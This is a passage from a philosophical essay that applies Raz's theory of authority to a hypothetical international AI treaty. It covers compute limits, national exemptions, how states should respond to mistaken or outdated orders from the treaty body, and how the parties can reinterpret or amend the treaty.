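Quigley also argues that coordination is not enough for authority, because tyrannies can coordinate people too, and that an authority must know better than its subjects. If so, even a common limit might not bind the best-informed state. But the example of tyranny shows only that coordination must serve good ends. The driver who organized the roadside rescue served a good end and knew no more than the others.

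Scherz's view that an institution binds all its member states or none would rule out even a narrow exemption, unless the treaty contained an exception clause. For compute limits and inspections, this gives the right result for both the United States and China. It is less convincing where states don't need to act alike. Suppose a pact body decides how hospitals should test a type of medical model, and each country uses only its own models. A country without specialists would do better by following the body, while the United States might do worse. If the body must bind both or neither, either the United States has to follow worse guidance than its own or the other country loses guidance it needs. Scherz could accept this because she does not base authority mainly on better guidance, but on Raz's theory it would be a mistake to require that the body bind both or neither.

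A pact could avoid much of the dispute by writing the exemption into its rules. It could allow any state whose laboratories passed a published test to approve such models itself, much as a license lets pharmacists handle drugs that other people may not. The United States and China could both qualify, and neither would have to accept the other's claim to have the best researchers. A country would lose the exemption if its laboratories later failed the test. The earlier MIRI text allows exemptions by activity rather than by country. Ten of the fifteen members of its council could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology.

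### When the pact body is wrong

In a passage Quigley quotes, Raz says that "even legitimate authorities make mistakes" and that we should conform to their directives even when they do. Otherwise governments would again second-guess every order.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz distinguishes between great mistakes and clear ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, of which exactly one is not a whole number, and gets a whole number. The answer is clearly wrong, though it may be off by very little. Another answer might be off by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. Raz takes no position on whether clearly mistaken directives are binding, but he says authority could still do its job if they were not, because people can spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning.

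An order to pause a training run that finished last month is clearly mistaken and harmless. If inspectors misread a test and ordered a country to stop its largest run for a year, the mistake might cost billions of dollars, but the government could prove it only by repeating the evaluation. The government should obey and appeal, because if governments could ignore orders they considered great mistakes, they would tend to ignore the ones that cost them most.

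Raz treats mistakes about jurisdiction differently. If an authority wrongly believes a matter falls within its powers, its decision is void, though subjects may still have reason to give it some weight if others have innocently relied on it. The earlier MIRI text allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Suppose the agency pauses a run it believes will use 10²³ FLOP, but the run needs only 10²¹. The order has no authority, and the government could show this with records of a run that kept sixteen H100s busy for less than 18 hours.

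But the same text says that the agency's activities may modify what counts as a dangerous AI activity. An agency that can redefine its own powers will rarely exceed them legally, but it would still exceed its authority in Raz's sense if it decided matters that states would handle better without it.

Quigley thinks Raz's account still requires obedience in cases where we clearly should disobey. In Quigley's example, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing its territory into districts and banning travel between them. Someone has a relative a few streets away, in another district, who is suffering without proper care. Getting a waiver would take time. Quigley thinks the person should cross the boundary to help, even though they are no expert on pandemics and the government drew the boundaries sensibly.

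Quigley calls this kind of knowledge of a particular case "accidental expertise". People cannot predict which matters they will have it on, so they cannot know in advance where the authority's field ends. They would have to keep asking whether to disobey, which exclusionary reasons were supposed to make unnecessary.

A pact could face a similar case. Suppose its technical body has paused every training run that uses a certain method. One country needs ten more days to finish a flood-forecasting model before the monsoon, but getting an exemption takes thirty days. Raz could reply that the order excludes only the reasons the body was supposed to weigh, and that the body knew nothing about this flood. But this reply is harder to make if the body knew, when it set the waiting period, that delays would sometimes lead to deaths.

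Quigley would replace exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience that certain warning signs can interrupt. This might suit a ministry well, because officials can write down the warning signs in advance. But a government that obeyed except when something seemed urgent to it would not reassure a rival much. The warning signs would have to be public and easy to check, such as an official flood warning, and in that case the pact might as well contain an emergency exemption that every member could use.

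### When a compute limit becomes obsolete

A limit that was right when it was set can become wrong as training methods improve. The MIRI paper estimates that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the paper's proposed limit. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in the earlier example, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 18 months. The paper proposes restrictions on AI research partly to prevent this, but they might not work perfectly.

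A government would not need experts to notice the problem. Quigley gives the example of US advice on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed in ways that non-experts could see were inconsistent. Similarly, if a pact body reported that new models within the limit were more capable than models it had banned, any minister who read the report could see that the limit was out of date.

A state can obey an outdated limit without doing anything dangerous, because the limit only forbids larger training runs. A government that stops at a tenth of the limit still complies. If its scientists think a run within the limit is dangerous, the government should stop the run, and it cannot defend itself afterward by saying that the body allowed it.

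The old limit can still bind states that want to exceed it. A larger run using the same methods would probably be more dangerous, and states that drop the old limit before agreeing on a new one have no common limit. But if the body knew about the problem for years and did nothing, states would have good reason to doubt that it was still a better judge than they were.

If the body cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep pace, the limit would fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about a week, and under the earlier MIRI text, a slightly smaller cluster could stay outside the monitored facilities. The limit might still be low enough to be safe, but states could no longer find out whether their rivals were complying with it. The body would then need to limit something else, such as what models can do in tests, which might require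 a different treaty.

### How a pact can change

Under the earlier MIRI text, the Director-General's emergency changes to the compute limit lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to confirm a new limit for every party. The procedure is fast, and states would know which limit was in force. But if the new limit were a tenth of the old one, the other parties could reasonably ask why six governments should decide how much growth everyone gives up.

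The parties to a treaty can also change it by how they interpret it. The legal scholar Adil Haque explains this in *The Inner Logic of International Law* (2022) with Raz's idea of a directed power. This is a power to change rights and duties, combined with a duty to use it in a certain way or for a certain purpose. Raz applied the idea to national courts, which develop the law by interpreting it. International courts have less power to do this, because their judgments bind only the parties to a case. Haque argues that states themselves hold the directed power to develop treaties.

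Under the Vienna Convention, states must interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in context and in light of its purpose. They must also consider later agreements about its meaning, and later practice that shows such agreement. For instance, the third Geneva Convention says that states must send prisoners of war home without delay once fighting ends, but in practice its parties now seem to agree that this does not mean sending prisoners home against their will.

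According to Haque, when several readings fit a treaty's words and purpose, the parties' agreement settles its meaning, though no state can settle it alone. In Raz's view, people can bind themselves and others even when they use a legal power mistakenly, so the agreement holds even if another reading would have been somewhat better. If the parties adopt a reading that the words don't allow, or one that defeats the treaty's purpose, they are trying to amend the treaty, which normally requires a separate procedure.

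Haque does not discuss AI, but the distinction is useful for a pact. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each and then merges them. Each run is within the limit of 10²⁴, but together they use nine times as much. The words "training run" could mean each of the ten or all of them together, and the purpose of preventing dangerous models favors the second reading. If the parties agree to count the runs together, they have interpreted the pact and don't need to amend it. But if training methods become more efficient, the parties can't lower the limit by agreeing that "10²⁴ operations" now means a third as many. They would need an amendment or a body with the power to set the number.

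Haque thinks that interpreting a treaty by its purpose often requires sound moral reasoning, so whether a new interpretation is legally valid may depend partly on whether it is morally right. Haque notes that Raz would presumably reject this, because Raz held that social facts alone determine what the law is. Raz's view has a practical advantage for an AI pact, because governments that disagree about how much risk is acceptable need to find out the current limit without first settling that disagreement.

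But a legally valid change does not automatically keep the pact's authority. If the parties agreed to count merged models separately because each had a laboratory that wanted to merge some, the new reading might be legally valid but would not help any of them avoid a catastrophe. A well-founded change can also fail for a time if states adopt it on different dates, since a government that has already cut its runs may see a rival's larger ones and suspect cheating. The body could reduce this risk by announcing a date and explaining what happens to runs already under way.

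Suppose the United States and China each let the other finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the pact's limit, and both say the parties now understand the limit to allow this. On Haque's account, this would not change the pact, because two parties cannot reinterpret it for all the others and because the new reading contradicts the text. The other members could treat both runs as breaches, although they might be unable to stop them.
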